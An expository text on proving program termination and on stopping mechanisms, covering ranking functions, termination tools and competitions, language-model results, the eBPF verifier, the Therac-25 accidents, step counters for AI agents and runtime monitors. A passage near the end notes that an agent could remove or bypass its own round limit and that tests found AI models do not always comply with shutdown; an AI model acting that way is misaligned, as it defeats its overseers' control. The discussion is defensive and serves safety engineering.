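The pair (x, y) falls in every round, so the program always stops, but no ranking function with whole-number values can prove it. Suppose one gave the starting configuration x = 2, y = 1 the value N. The user could send "next", enter N + 1 for y, and then send other signals, which would keep the loop going for N + 1 more rounds. A value that starts at N can't fall that many times. For the same reason, no deadline fixed at the start is long enough for every run.

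### Microsoft's Terminator

*Send in the Terminator* (Stix, 2006) describes why Microsoft wanted a tool to prove that programs stop. Makers of printers and music players wrote faulty drivers, the software that connects a device to Windows, which left users staring at a frozen hourglass. The usual method was to search for one ranking function for the whole program. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011) write in *Proving Program Termination* that nobody had ever applied this method successfully to large programs. Their prover, Terminator, combines many small ranking functions. An earlier paper by the three, *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, reports that Terminator could handle more than 20,000 lines of code. They had tested it on device drivers.

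Terminator looks for a *transition invariant*. Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Transition Invariants*, define this as a relation that holds between any configuration in a run and every later one, however many steps apart they are. They proved that a program always halts exactly when it has a transition invariant made up of finitely many well-founded relations. For Choice, two are enough:

- T1: x was at least 0 and is now lower.
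- T2: y was above 0 and is now lower.

For any two configurations at the top of the loop in the same run, T1 or T2 holds. If the user sent "next" between them, x is lower in the later one, so T1 holds. Otherwise y is lower, so T2 holds. Unlike the proof with the pair, this one doesn't require working out which of the two numbers takes priority.

The proof that this is enough uses Ramsey's theorem, a result about colouring pairs:

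1. Suppose that the program runs forever. Colour each pair of configurations red if T1 holds between the earlier and the later one, and blue if only T2 does.
2. By Ramsey's theorem, some endless selection of these configurations has pairs of only one colour.
3. If that colour is red, x falls from each selected configuration to the next, forever, without going below zero. If it is blue, y does. Both are impossible.

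Checking that each round of a loop lowers some number isn't enough to prove that the loop stops. Suppose each round either subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y, or does the reverse. One of the two numbers falls in every round, but if x and y both start at 2, alternating the two moves brings them both back to 2 every second round, so the loop never ends.

Terminator builds its list of relations step by step:

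1. Start with an empty list.
2. Search for two configurations at the same point in a loop, one reachable from the other, that no relation on the list covers. To do this, the tool adds code that saves the variables at an arbitrary moment and compares them with later values. A safety checker then looks for a comparison that fails.
3. If the checker proves that no comparison can fail, the program always halts.
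4. If one can fail, the checker returns a path round the loop. Look for a ranking function that shows this path can't repeat forever, add the matching relation to the list and go back to step 2.
5. If there seems to be no such ranking function, try to prove that the path can repeat forever. If that fails too, answer "don't know".

On Choice, the first path might be the one that subtracts 1 from y, which adds T2 to the list. The path through "next" then adds T1, and after that no comparison can fail.

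This procedure breaks up the question of whether a program halts on every input, which asks whether for every input there is a step at which the program stops. The claim that the relations cover every pair is simpler because it has only the "for every" part, so a finite run can refute it. Checking this claim is a safety question, which is still undecidable, so the checker may fail to settle it, and the list of relations may keep growing without end.

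The method works well on loops that at first seem to be moving away from their stopping point. *Proving programs terminate using well orderings, Ramsey Theory, and Matrices* (2011) discusses a loop in which x may rise for a very long time before it falls. In one such loop, each round adds y to x and then subtracts 1 from y, and the loop ends when x is no longer above 0. Starting from x = 1 and y = 3, x goes 1, 4, 6, 7, 7, 6, 4, 1, −3. Two simple relations cover every pair of earlier and later states: either y was at least 0 and is now lower, or x was above 0 and is now lower.

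### Size-change termination

Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram introduced a related method in 2001 for programs made of functions that call one another. It uses only information about which arguments get smaller from one call to the next. Ackermann's function, defined on whole numbers, is a good test:

```
A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m - 1, 1)
A(m, n) = A(m - 1, A(m, n - 1))
```

A call to A(m, n) can lead to A(m, n − 1) or to a call with first argument m − 1 and an unknown second argument, so the first argument never rises. In an endless chain of calls, either m would fall infinitely often, or from some point on m would stay the same and n would fall at every call. Neither can happen, so the function always returns an answer.

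To automate this, a tool draws a small graph for each call, with arrows from old arguments to new ones marked "smaller" or "no larger". It joins graphs end to end to describe sequences of calls. Only finitely many graphs are possible, so joining them eventually produces nothing new. The tool then checks each graph that leads from a function back to itself and stays the same when joined to itself. If every such graph has an arrow marked "smaller" from some argument to that same argument, the program always halts. The justification again relies on Ramsey's theorem. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) traces the theorem's use in termination proofs back to work by Geser in 1990.

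The test on the graphs is decidable, though PSPACE-complete. It considers only size, so it finds no falling value in a loop that counts j up to 100 unless someone adds 100 − j as a value to track. Proving that a program stops also doesn't show how long it will take. For example, A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and no computer could ever finish computing it by these three rules.

### Proving that a program runs forever

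To prove that a program can run forever, a tool looks for a *recurrent set*, a set of configurations that meets three conditions:

1. The program can reach some configuration in the set.
2. No configuration in the set is a halting one.
3. From every configuration in the set, at least one possible next step leads to another configuration in the set.

The pump controller with an unlimited counter had an endless run in which no configuration repeated. A recurrent set gives a short proof that this controller can run forever. The set contains (RUN, n) and (ALARM, n) for every n. The signal *fault* leads from (RUN, n) to (ALARM, n), and *ok* leads from there to (RUN, n + 1), so the controller can always stay in the set.

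Tools can search for recurrent sets much as they search for ranking functions, by taking a path through a loop and solving for inequalities that the path preserves. If a loop adds y to x while x is above 0, the set "x is above 0 and y is at least 0" is recurrent, because each pass through the loop leaves both statements true. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mention in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) that Raad and colleagues used recurrent sets in 2024 to study code bases with millions of lines.

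A tool can look for a termination proof and a recurrent set at the same time, but for some programs it will find neither.

### How well the tools do

Beyer and Strejček report on SV-COMP, an annual software verification competition with a termination category. In the SV-COMP (2026) results, that category contained 2,146 C programs, of which 1,346 always halt and 800 can run forever. A separate category included termination questions about 215 Linux device drivers.

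| Tool | Score in the termination category (maximum 3,734) | Score on device drivers (maximum 257) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 37 |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 201 |
| AProVE | 2,077 | did not compete |

PROTON won the termination category with 90% of the maximum score, but it scored only 14% on the drivers, where UAutomizer scored 78%. A tool's high score on one collection of programs is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

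The answers aren't all proofs either. Sultan and colleagues describe PROTON as sound when it detects endless runs, but say it falls back on "high-confidence" checks for termination. *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) covers the July 2026 Termination Competition, an older contest with its own problems. It reports that AProVE, which had won the category for C programs by 12 points, produced a faulty termination proof. Two other tools, VeryMax and KoAT, gave contradictory answers, and the conflict could not be resolved.

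A tool that makes mistakes is still useful if something simpler can check its evidence. Until recently, software verification tools had no common format for evidence that a program halts. Beyer and colleagues designed one based on transition invariants, and in a trial at SV-COMP 2026, 11 tools produced evidence in this format and 4 checked it. For the inner loop of Nested, for example, the evidence can be the claim that x − y has fallen or x has fallen. Claiming only that x − y has fallen would be wrong, because it rises from 1 to 2 between x = 3, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 0.

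### Language models

Sultan and colleagues gave language models the 2,328 termination problems from SV-COMP 2025. They sampled ten answers per program and counted the result as "unknown" unless the answers agreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind PROTON and ahead of UAutomizer. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason step by step before answering, scored 546. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

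Models earned two points for correctly answering that a program halts, and they didn't have to prove it. Correctly answering that a program can run forever earned one point, but only if the model also described an endless run in a form that a separate program could check. GPT-5 gave a valid description for only 41.4% of its correct answers of this kind, and Claude for 40.7%. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads running at once.

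The models did better when they could use a formula, such as "x is above 0 and y is at least 0", to describe the inputs that make a program run forever. On 40 short programs, Claude's first formula was exactly right 87% of the time. This fell to 77% on 40 programs whose conditions involved products and squares.

An engineer can't rely on a model's unproved claim that a program halts, even if the model is nearly always right. But a model can also propose a ranking function, as Kamath and colleagues had models do in 2024, and a sound tool can then check it. With that check, a wrong proposal wastes some time but can't get a non-halting program approved.

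### Languages in which every program halts

A programmer can avoid searching for a proof by writing in a language in which every program halts on every input. The simplest such language has only counted loops, whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. A halting decider for this language can answer "halts" every time.

This has a price. Suppose that every program in a language halts, and that someone could write an interpreter in the same language, a program run(p, x) that returns whatever number p returns on x. They could then also write:

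```
program Next(p):
    return run(p, p) + 1
```

On its own text, Next would have to return a number one larger than the number it returns, which is impossible. So a language of this kind can't contain its own interpreter, although the interpreter would halt on every program in the language. (In an ordinary language there is no contradiction, because Next simply never returns when given its own text.)

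The language of counted loops also cannot express Ackermann's function. Richer languages such as Agda and Rocq (formerly the proof checker Coq) allow it. They accept a recursive function if their checkers can verify that an argument gets smaller with each call, and they reject many other functions that would halt. They are strict because they treat programs as proofs, and an endless program could pass for a proof of a false statement.

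In practice, a programmer can fit almost any computation into such a language by adding a step limit, so that it stops after, say, 2^64 steps, finished or not. That makes the guarantee easy to get but not very informative, since even three nested loops of a billion rounds each would take about 32 billion years at a billion rounds per second.

### The Linux verifier

Linux lets administrators load small programs into the running kernel, the core of the operating system, for instance to filter network traffic. An endless loop there could freeze the whole computer, so eBPF, the system that runs these programs, includes a verifier. It examines each program before it runs and rejects any it can't show to be safe and to finish.

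The verifier follows the paths through the program one instruction at a time and tracks the values that each register could hold. Until Linux 5.3, released in 2019, it rejected every program that contained a loop. It now accepts loops that it can follow round by round until they end. It gives up after processing a million instructions, a limit introduced in Linux 5.2. This total covers all the paths it follows, so a short program with many branches can exceed it. Users without special privileges are also limited to programs of at most 4,096 instructions.

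A loop that runs ten instructions 1,000 times uses 10,000 of the one million instructions the verifier allows. If the same loop ran 200,000 times, it would need two million, so the verifier would reject it even though it clearly ends.

Linux 5.17 added a function called bpf_loop for longer loops. The programmer supplies the body of the loop, and the kernel counts the rounds and allows at most 8,388,608. The verifier then only has to check the body. But if one such loop is nested inside another, the inner body can run about 70 trillion times, which would take almost 20 hours at a billionth of a second per run. The verifier can guarantee that this program will finish, but the computer could still be frozen for hours.

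### What a gatekeeper has to admit

Pérez-Acle gives a general condition for when this kind of gatekeeper can work. Let P be the set of programs that the gatekeeper may admit, such as all those that halt on every input. Let O be the smaller set of programs that it must admit because somebody needs them. The gatekeeper needs a set A that contains all of O and nothing outside P. A may include or leave out any program that is in P but not in O.

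A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. The theorem holds because, given a decidable set, the gatekeeper can run the set's decision procedure and admit the programs that pass. Conversely, the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set.

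If O contains every program that halts on every input, no suitable A exists, because O then equals P, which isn't even confirmable. But if a plant needs only shutdown routines built from counted loops, A can be the set of programs whose loops are all counted, and a checker can recognise these from their text.

Pérez-Acle classes the programs that the eBPF verifier accepts as a decidable set that leaves out some safe programs. Whether it leaves out anything in O depends on what people need to run. If it does, they can rewrite the excluded program until the verifier accepts it. Another option is proof-carrying code, where the program's author sends a proof with the program and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

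For small finite systems, a simple test may accept every system that always answers. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with models of three to five states, the test "the graph has no cycles" accepted exactly the models that always answer. The corresponding simple test for keeping a secret, "publish nothing", accepted only 35.3% of the acceptable models with three states and 10.9% of those with five.

### The Riemann search program

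Sometimes a proof about one short program needs new mathematics. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about the divisors of whole numbers, which a program can test one number at a time:

```
program Riemann:
    for n = 2, 3, 4, ...:
        let H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n
        if the divisors of n add up to more than H + e^H × ln(H):
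            halt
```

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, which is below the limit of about 28.32, so the program continues. It halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

A recurrent set for this program is easy to write down. It consists of all the configurations in which the program is still running. The first two conditions obviously hold. The third is that the test never succeeds for any n, which is the Riemann hypothesis. Running the program could never have established that, but Alpöge's proof of November 2026 does, so the program never halts.

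## Can a program be relied on to stop itself when it misbehaves?

A proof that a program stops describes the program as its author wrote it, running on a computer that works. Once something has gone wrong, either assumption may be false. Programmers therefore often put a rule into the program itself: if something is wrong, stop. For a pump, it might look like this:

```
program Fill:
    turn on the motor
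    repeat:
        pump one batch of water
        if the pressure reading is above 8:
            call Shutdown
```

Shutdown is a short routine that turns off the motor and halts. The rule works only if four things are true:

- The program reaches the check.
- The check recognises the fault.
- The fault hasn't damaged the check or the data it uses.
- The stopping code runs to its end.

### How each condition can fail

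A program may get stuck before it reaches the check:

```
repeat:
    wait until the flow meter has counted one batch
    if the pressure reading is above 8:
        call Shutdown
```

If something blocks the pipe, no water flows and the meter never finishes counting the batch. The program keeps waiting for the count and never reaches the check, even though the blockage is making the pressure rise.

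A check can also run on time and miss the fault:

```
reading = the true pressure or 6, whichever is smaller
if reading is above 8:
    call Shutdown
```

The first line describes a sensor whose scale ends at 6. However high the pressure goes, the reading never passes 8.

Or the fault may damage the data that the check relies on:

```
limit = 8
repeat:
    store the operator's note in the 20 characters before limit
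    pump one batch of water
    if the pressure reading is above limit:
        call Shutdown
```

A longer note overwrites the memory that holds the limit. If the extra characters happen to represent 7,000, the check still runs and reads the pressure correctly, but it detects no problem.

Finally, the stopping code may not finish:

```
procedure Shutdown:
    while the job queue is not empty:
        do the next job
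    turn off the motor
    halt
```

If a stuck button adds jobs faster than the pump can do them, the motor never turns off. The shutdown routine has no fixed deadline, and as the mortality problem showed, a routine needs one if it must work from any corrupted state.

A programmer can add a second check to watch the first, but the second check has to meet the same four conditions. It helps if the two are likely to fail for different reasons. But two checks in one program usually share a processor, memory and clock, so a frozen processor disables both.

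### What undecidability contributes

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program reaches the check or whether its stopping code finishes. The second is a question about halting, and the first is just as hard, like the earlier question about reaching line 40. If either question is asked about every input, no procedure can even confirm every program for which the answer is yes.

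This limits tools that must handle any program, but someone writing a stop can choose a program that is easy to prove things about. In the blocked-pipe example, the programmer could change the first line of the loop to "wait until the flow meter has counted one batch or ten seconds have passed". The program then reaches the check about every ten seconds whatever the meter does, as long as the clock works.

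If halting were decidable, a perfect decider could find the endless wait, the overlong note and the endless queue if someone asked about them, because all three follow from the program's text and its possible inputs. But some ordinary faults would remain. The decider couldn't determine where the sensor's scale ends without a description of the sensor, predict that a stray particle will flip a bit in the computer's memory, or show that 8 was the wrong limit for this pipe.

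### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from official documents, letters and lawsuits.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which kept the beam off unless the machine was set up correctly. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

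The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the equipment that turned the beam into an even field of X-rays absorbed so much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could kill the patient.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and Leveson and Turner explain that it checked for edits only during the first part of that process. As a result, the turntable was set for electrons and the beam for X-rays, and nothing checked that the two matched.

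The machine shut off the beam, but only after about 0.3 seconds. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the prescribed 180. The beam had also overloaded the dose sensors, which then read low, so the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202. It also showed a "treatment pause", which the operator could clear with one key. She was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed it, and the beam came on again. According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, the software allowed up to five such restarts before it required a full reset. The patient died five months later. The same error killed another patient treated at the clinic in April.

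A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While preparing a treatment, the software repeated a set-up routine several hundred times. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```
add 1 to flag        (flag is one byte, so 255 + 1 gives 0)
if flag is not 0:
    check the turntable position
```

Any flag value other than 0 was supposed to mean that the turntable's position still needed checking. The routine added 1 to the flag on each pass, so on every 256th pass the flag rolled over to 0 and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments, and the beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light. AECL's measurements suggested a total dose of 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL fixed the error by having the routine set the flag to a fixed number other than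 0.

A perfect halting decider could have found the rollover error if someone had used it to check whether the beam could ever come on with the turntable in the wrong position. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, so it did not include that check.

The Therac-20 contained the Tyler error too. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, and the physicist Frank Borger traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The protective circuits had kept the beam off. This is stronger evidence for independent interlocks than the accidents alone, because the same software error led to deaths on the Therac-25 but only blown fuses and tripped breakers on the Therac-20.

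Repairing one fault at a time did not make the Therac-25 safe. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the switches that monitored the turntable and told customers that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. The Yakima machine was modified in September 1985 and overdosed a patient that December. The US Food and Drug Administration eventually required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

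Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers must make the whole system safe despite errors in its software. They blame the accidents not only on the missing interlocks but also on poor testing, unrealistic risk estimates and AECL's failure to follow up accident reports.

### The case for building the stop in

Leveson and Turner note that software can contain protection against its own errors, and they don't reject built-in stops. AECL's final list of changes included new software checks as well as hardware changes.

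A program can check internal values that are hard to see from outside, such as two totals that should agree. It can cancel a command before sending it, and it can stop in a sensible order, for instance by closing a valve before turning off a motor. A built-in stop requires few extra resources and is present wherever the program runs.

Melo and colleagues go further and argue that designers should build AI systems so that they always reach a final state, instead of training an arbitrary system and then trying to verify it. Their analysis goes through the layers of a modern AI system:

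1. *One pass through a neural network always ends.* It is a fixed amount of arithmetic, and it remains so if finitely many networks are joined together.
2. *Writing a text need not end.* A language model runs one pass for each token, a word or piece of a word, and finishes when it produces a special token that marks the end. Nothing guarantees that it ever will. Developers therefore cut it off after a fixed number of tokens.
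3. *An agent need not end either.* An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it requests and feeds back the results. If this outer loop runs until the model declares the task finished, the limit on each text doesn't limit the number of texts.
4. *A counter for the whole run restores the guarantee.* When it reaches its limit, the system moves to a final state that no input can make it leave, like STOPPED in the pump's table.

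An agent with both limits might look like this:

```
program Agent(task):
    rounds = 0
    while the task is unfinished and rounds is below 50:
        text = ""
        while text has no end mark and is under 4,000 tokens:
            add the model's next token to text
        carry out the action that text requests
        add 1 to rounds
    halt
```

The model can run at most 50 × 4,000 = 200,000 passes, and 50 − rounds is a ranking function for the outer loop. But the proof holds only if every action ends. If the model's output makes the agent run a program that loops forever, the agent waits forever and the counter stays where it is, so each action needs its own time limit.

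Melo and colleagues want guaranteed halting partly so that they can filter the network's outputs. They assume a judge, a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects the network's output, the system returns a fixed output that the judge accepts. The judge needs a finished output to examine, so this filter would not work on a network that never halts.

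They also propose a softer way to make a system stop, which is to subtract a growing cost from its reward:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time t and eventually exceeds every possible reward. For example, if no reward is above 100 and the penalty after t minutes is e^(0.1t), the penalty exceeds any reward after about 46 minutes. However, this stops only a system that really chooses its actions to maximise U and can end the penalty by stopping. Melo and colleagues themselves worry that a model may pursue one objective in training and another in use. The penalty wouldn't constrain such a model, whereas a counter in the surrounding program doesn't depend on the model's objective.

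### What guaranteed halting doesn't settle

According to Melo and colleagues, once an AI system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too, including whether it is *aligned*, which here means that the judge would accept its output for every input. This is true only with a further condition. The following program halts on every input:

```
program Late(n):
    run M on w for n steps
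    if M has halted by then:
        open the valve
    halt
```

The program never opens the valve if and only if M runs forever on w, and no algorithm can decide whether M runs forever on w for every M and w. So even among programs that all halt, safety can be undecidable, because there are infinitely many inputs. Melo and colleagues avoid this in their neural network example by fixing the length of the input. A fixed limit on the total number of steps also works, because a program can then read only a limited amount of input.

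Even then, a check that is possible in principle may be far too slow, as exhaustive searches of finite machines can be. Melo and colleagues accept that such checks may not be feasible and suggest limiting the number of states to something like 2^80. One computer checking a billion states per second would take about 38 million years to examine that many, and a million such computers would take about 38 years.

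They also say that a system that always halts need not be aligned. An agent limited to 50 rounds can do damage in the first one. The filter helps only if the judge is right, and a judge that looks at each action separately may approve two that are harmful together, such as opening two valves whose contents react.

### Counters in real agents

Popular toolkits for building agents offer limits on the number of rounds, but developers don't always use them correctly. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches an agent's code for cycles, much as the graph search did for the pump controller. The tool looks for cycles that can keep calling a model or another costly operation, then checks whether a reliable limit covers the whole cycle.

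The researchers ran it on 6,549 publicly available agent projects. It reported 74 possible faults, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. In 26 of the 68, the loop's exit depended on the model's output. For example, whenever the model's reply was empty or malformed, an assistant published by NVIDIA added a request for a real answer to the conversation and called the model again. It had no limit on the number of attempts, so a model that kept returning empty replies would have kept the loop going.

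A limit can also be in the wrong place:

```
repeat:
    run an agent for at most 10 rounds
    ask a second model whether the result is good enough
until the answer is "yes"
```

Each run of the agent ends, but the outer loop may not.

The confirmed faults are loops that could run without limit, but the study doesn't show how often they do so in use. The number of affected projects also isn't a reliable estimate of how common the problem is, because the tool can miss loops.

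A counter that covers the whole loop does stop it. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about long videos and must give an answer when it reaches its step limit. In a test on 217 questions that tended to send agents into endless loops, every run with the forced answer ended, whatever the limit. Accuracy was highest with a limit of 125 steps, at 43.8%, so more than half of the answers were still wrong. Raising the limit to 150 did not improve accuracy.

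The agent must also be unable to alter or bypass the counter. If it can edit the file that contains its own loop, it can remove the limit, perhaps while trying to fix an unrelated error. If it can start a second copy of itself, the copy's counter begins at zero. Leaving the decision to the model is even less dependable. Recent controlled tests found that AI models do not always comply with shutdown, although Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers the evidence too limited to show that they would resist it when a catastrophe was at stake.

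## What can a separate monitor guarantee by halting a program?

A *monitor* is a mechanism outside a program that watches the program's actions while it runs and can halt it. It lets the earlier program RunThenOpen carry out its simulation, even forever, and if the program issues the command to open the valve, the monitor halts it before the command takes effect. Unlike an advance checker, the monitor doesn't have to predict whether the simulation will ever finish.

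The same timing matters for AI agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that checking the next action before it runs can prevent a breach that a later check could only record.

### A rule written as a table

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider gave an exact account of monitors that work by halting a program. Such a monitor enforces a rule written as a *security automaton*, which, much like the pump controller, has a set of states, a starting state and a table of transitions. Its inputs are the actions that the program is about to take. Before each action, the monitor looks up the current state and the action in the table. If the entry gives a new state, the program takes the action and the automaton moves to that state. If the entry is empty, the monitor halts the program.

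One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. For a secret file, the automaton starts in UNREAD and has this table:

| Current state | Read the secret file | Send a message | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNREAD | READ | UNREAD | UNREAD |
| READ | READ | no entry, so halt | READ |

Here are two runs:

| Actions the program attempts | States of the automaton | Result |
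|---|---|---|
| send, read, calculate, read | UNREAD, UNREAD, READ, READ, READ | The monitor accepts every action |
| send, read, calculate, send | UNREAD, UNREAD, READ, READ | The monitor halts the program before the second message |

The monitor only has to record whether the program has read the file. It doesn't analyse the program's text or the message, so it would also halt a program that read the file and then sent someone the time of day. The rule is stricter than secrecy requires, which makes it easy to check.

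### Why halting enforces only safety properties

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor sees a single run, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
2. The monitor can't see the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, it can't let the program continue in the hope that later actions will put things right, because the program might stop first. So if a beginning breaks the rule, every continuation of it must break the rule too.
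3. If the monitor halts a program, it does so after finitely many actions. So every run that breaks the rule must have a finite beginning that already breaks it.

Together, these conditions define a safety property. Under them, every initial part of a compliant run also complies. Halting is therefore an acceptable response, because cutting a run short can't cause a breach.

Secrecy fails the first condition, because finding out whether a program's output depends on a secret requires comparing runs with different secrets. "Every customer who pays eventually gets the service" fails the third, because the service might always come later. A security automaton can stop a seller's program from doing anything except serve a customer who has paid, but a program that then does nothing obeys the automaton's rule and still leaves the customer without service.

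### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with static checks and with rewriting. A rewriter changes a program before it runs so that the new version obeys the rule. If the program already obeyed the rule, the rewriter must preserve its behaviour.

| Mechanism | Rules it can enforce | Example |
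|---|---|---|
| Static check | Exactly the decidable ones | The program halts within 100 steps |
| Monitor | At most those whose breaches are confirmable (level Π⁰₁) | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
| Rewriter | No level of the arithmetical hierarchy matches them | The program behaves as if a secret file didn't exist |

If a monitor can enforce a rule, a procedure can detect every program that breaks it. The procedure runs the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, applying the monitor's check to each finite beginning of a run. If some run breaks the rule, the procedure eventually finds it. There may not be a procedure that can confirm every program that complies. For example, a monitor can keep every program away from the boot sector, even though no procedure can confirm every program that would have stayed away without the monitor.

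A rewriter can change the program so that any list of files it requests omits the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine which kind of program it has. A monitor that compared two running copies, one with the file and one without, might have to wait indefinitely for the slower copy.

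Rewriting programs cannot enforce every rule, even when compliance can be confirmed. One example is the rule that a program must halt on at least one input, where two programs count as equivalent if they halt on the same inputs. Suppose a rewriter could enforce this rule. For any program M, let N be a program that takes a number i and an input x, runs M on x for i steps, halts if M has halted by then, and otherwise loops forever. The rewritten N must halt on some input, and we can find one, say (j, y), by running it on all inputs side by side. We then run M on y for j steps. If M halts within those steps, we know that it halts on at least one input. If it doesn't, the original N loops on (j, y) while the rewritten N halts, so the rewriter has changed N's behaviour. It may do that only to a program that breaks the rule, so N halts on no input, and neither does M. This method would decide whether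 any given program halts on at least one input, which is impossible.

The table gives only an upper limit for monitors because some breaches become visible too late. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. Suppose a program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service lends the resource to a second program, and the first program then uses it again. The monitor can detect the breach only then, when both programs already have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, at the time of the signal, whether the first program might ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem.

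To enforce a rule, a monitor must also have a response that the rule allows. A monitor that can only halt programs can't enforce a rule that a program must never halt. This would matter for a program that runs a ventilator, because stopping it would harm the patient.

### Holding actions back

Some monitors can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied *edit automata*, which can suppress an action or insert one that the program didn't attempt.

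Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. This rule isn't a safety property, because a confirmation could always come later. When the program attempts a payment, an edit automaton can hold the payment back while letting the program continue as if it had gone through. If the program later attempts the confirmation, the automaton releases the payment and then the confirmation. If the program never attempts it, the payment is never made. The rule holds in both cases, although the automaton can't make the program confirm anything.

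Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every *renewal property* that allows a program to do nothing and for which an algorithm can check whether a finite run complies. In a renewal property, an endless run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually write an audit entry".

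"The program eventually halts" is not a renewal property. An endless run violates it, even though each of the run's infinitely many finite beginnings would have complied if the program had stopped there. An edit automaton enforcing this rule would have to let every finite run through unchanged, so it could never intervene in an endless one.

Holding an action back also works only if the program can continue without the action's real effects. If the program needs a reply to an email before it can continue, for example, the monitor can't hold the email until it has seen what the program does next.

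### Actions that a monitor can't prevent

A monitor can't enforce every safety property, because the event that completes a breach may be outside its control. Schneider's example is a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. A log can prove that someone waited too long, but the monitor can't prevent the breach because it can't stop time. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

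Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this distinction into the theory. They divide actions into *controllable* ones, which a monitor can prevent by halting the system, and *only observable* ones, which it can see but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable. Compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can prevent a login that comes too early. It can enforce this rule.
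- A delivery must follow every request within three time units, unless the system stops first. If the program makes a request and then does nothing, the fourth tick completes the breach. The monitor can't enforce this rule, because it can halt the system only in place of a controllable action, and there isn't one.

Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. Every breach must be completed by an action the monitor can prevent, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite run can still be part of a compliant run, and a system that has done nothing must comply. Checking whether a monitor can enforce a rule is decidable, though PSPACE-complete, if the rule is given as a finite automaton. It is undecidable if the rule is given as an automaton with a stack, even though halting is decidable for programs with one stack.

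Control engineers made a similar distinction in the 1980s, in *supervisory control theory*. Its founders, Ramadge and Wonham, survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). They model a machine as a graph whose arrows are events. For example, a machine can be idle, working or down, and its events are starting a job, finishing it, breaking down and being repaired. A supervisor can disable controllable events, such as starting a job, but not uncontrollable ones, such as breaking down. Lima (2002), in *Supervision of DES*, lists faults and hardware limitations among the uncontrollable events. In the basic theory, a supervisor also can't force an event to happen.

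For a finite machine and a set of forbidden states, a supervisor can be worked out from the graph:

1. Mark the forbidden states.
2. Mark every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a marked state, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
3. If the starting state is marked, no supervisor can enforce the rule. Otherwise, disable every controllable event that leads from an unmarked state to a marked one.

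### A supervisor for the pump

Suppose a supervisor sits between the original pump controller and the motor. It can block commands that start the motor, but it can't change what the sensor reports. It must keep the pump from ever entering ALARM. Step 1 marks ALARM. Step 2 marks RUN, because a fault there leads to ALARM and the supervisor can't block a fault. IDLE remains unmarked, because the pump can go from IDLE to RUN only by starting the motor. Step 3 therefore blocks the start command, which keeps the pump out of ALARM but also prevents it from pumping any water.

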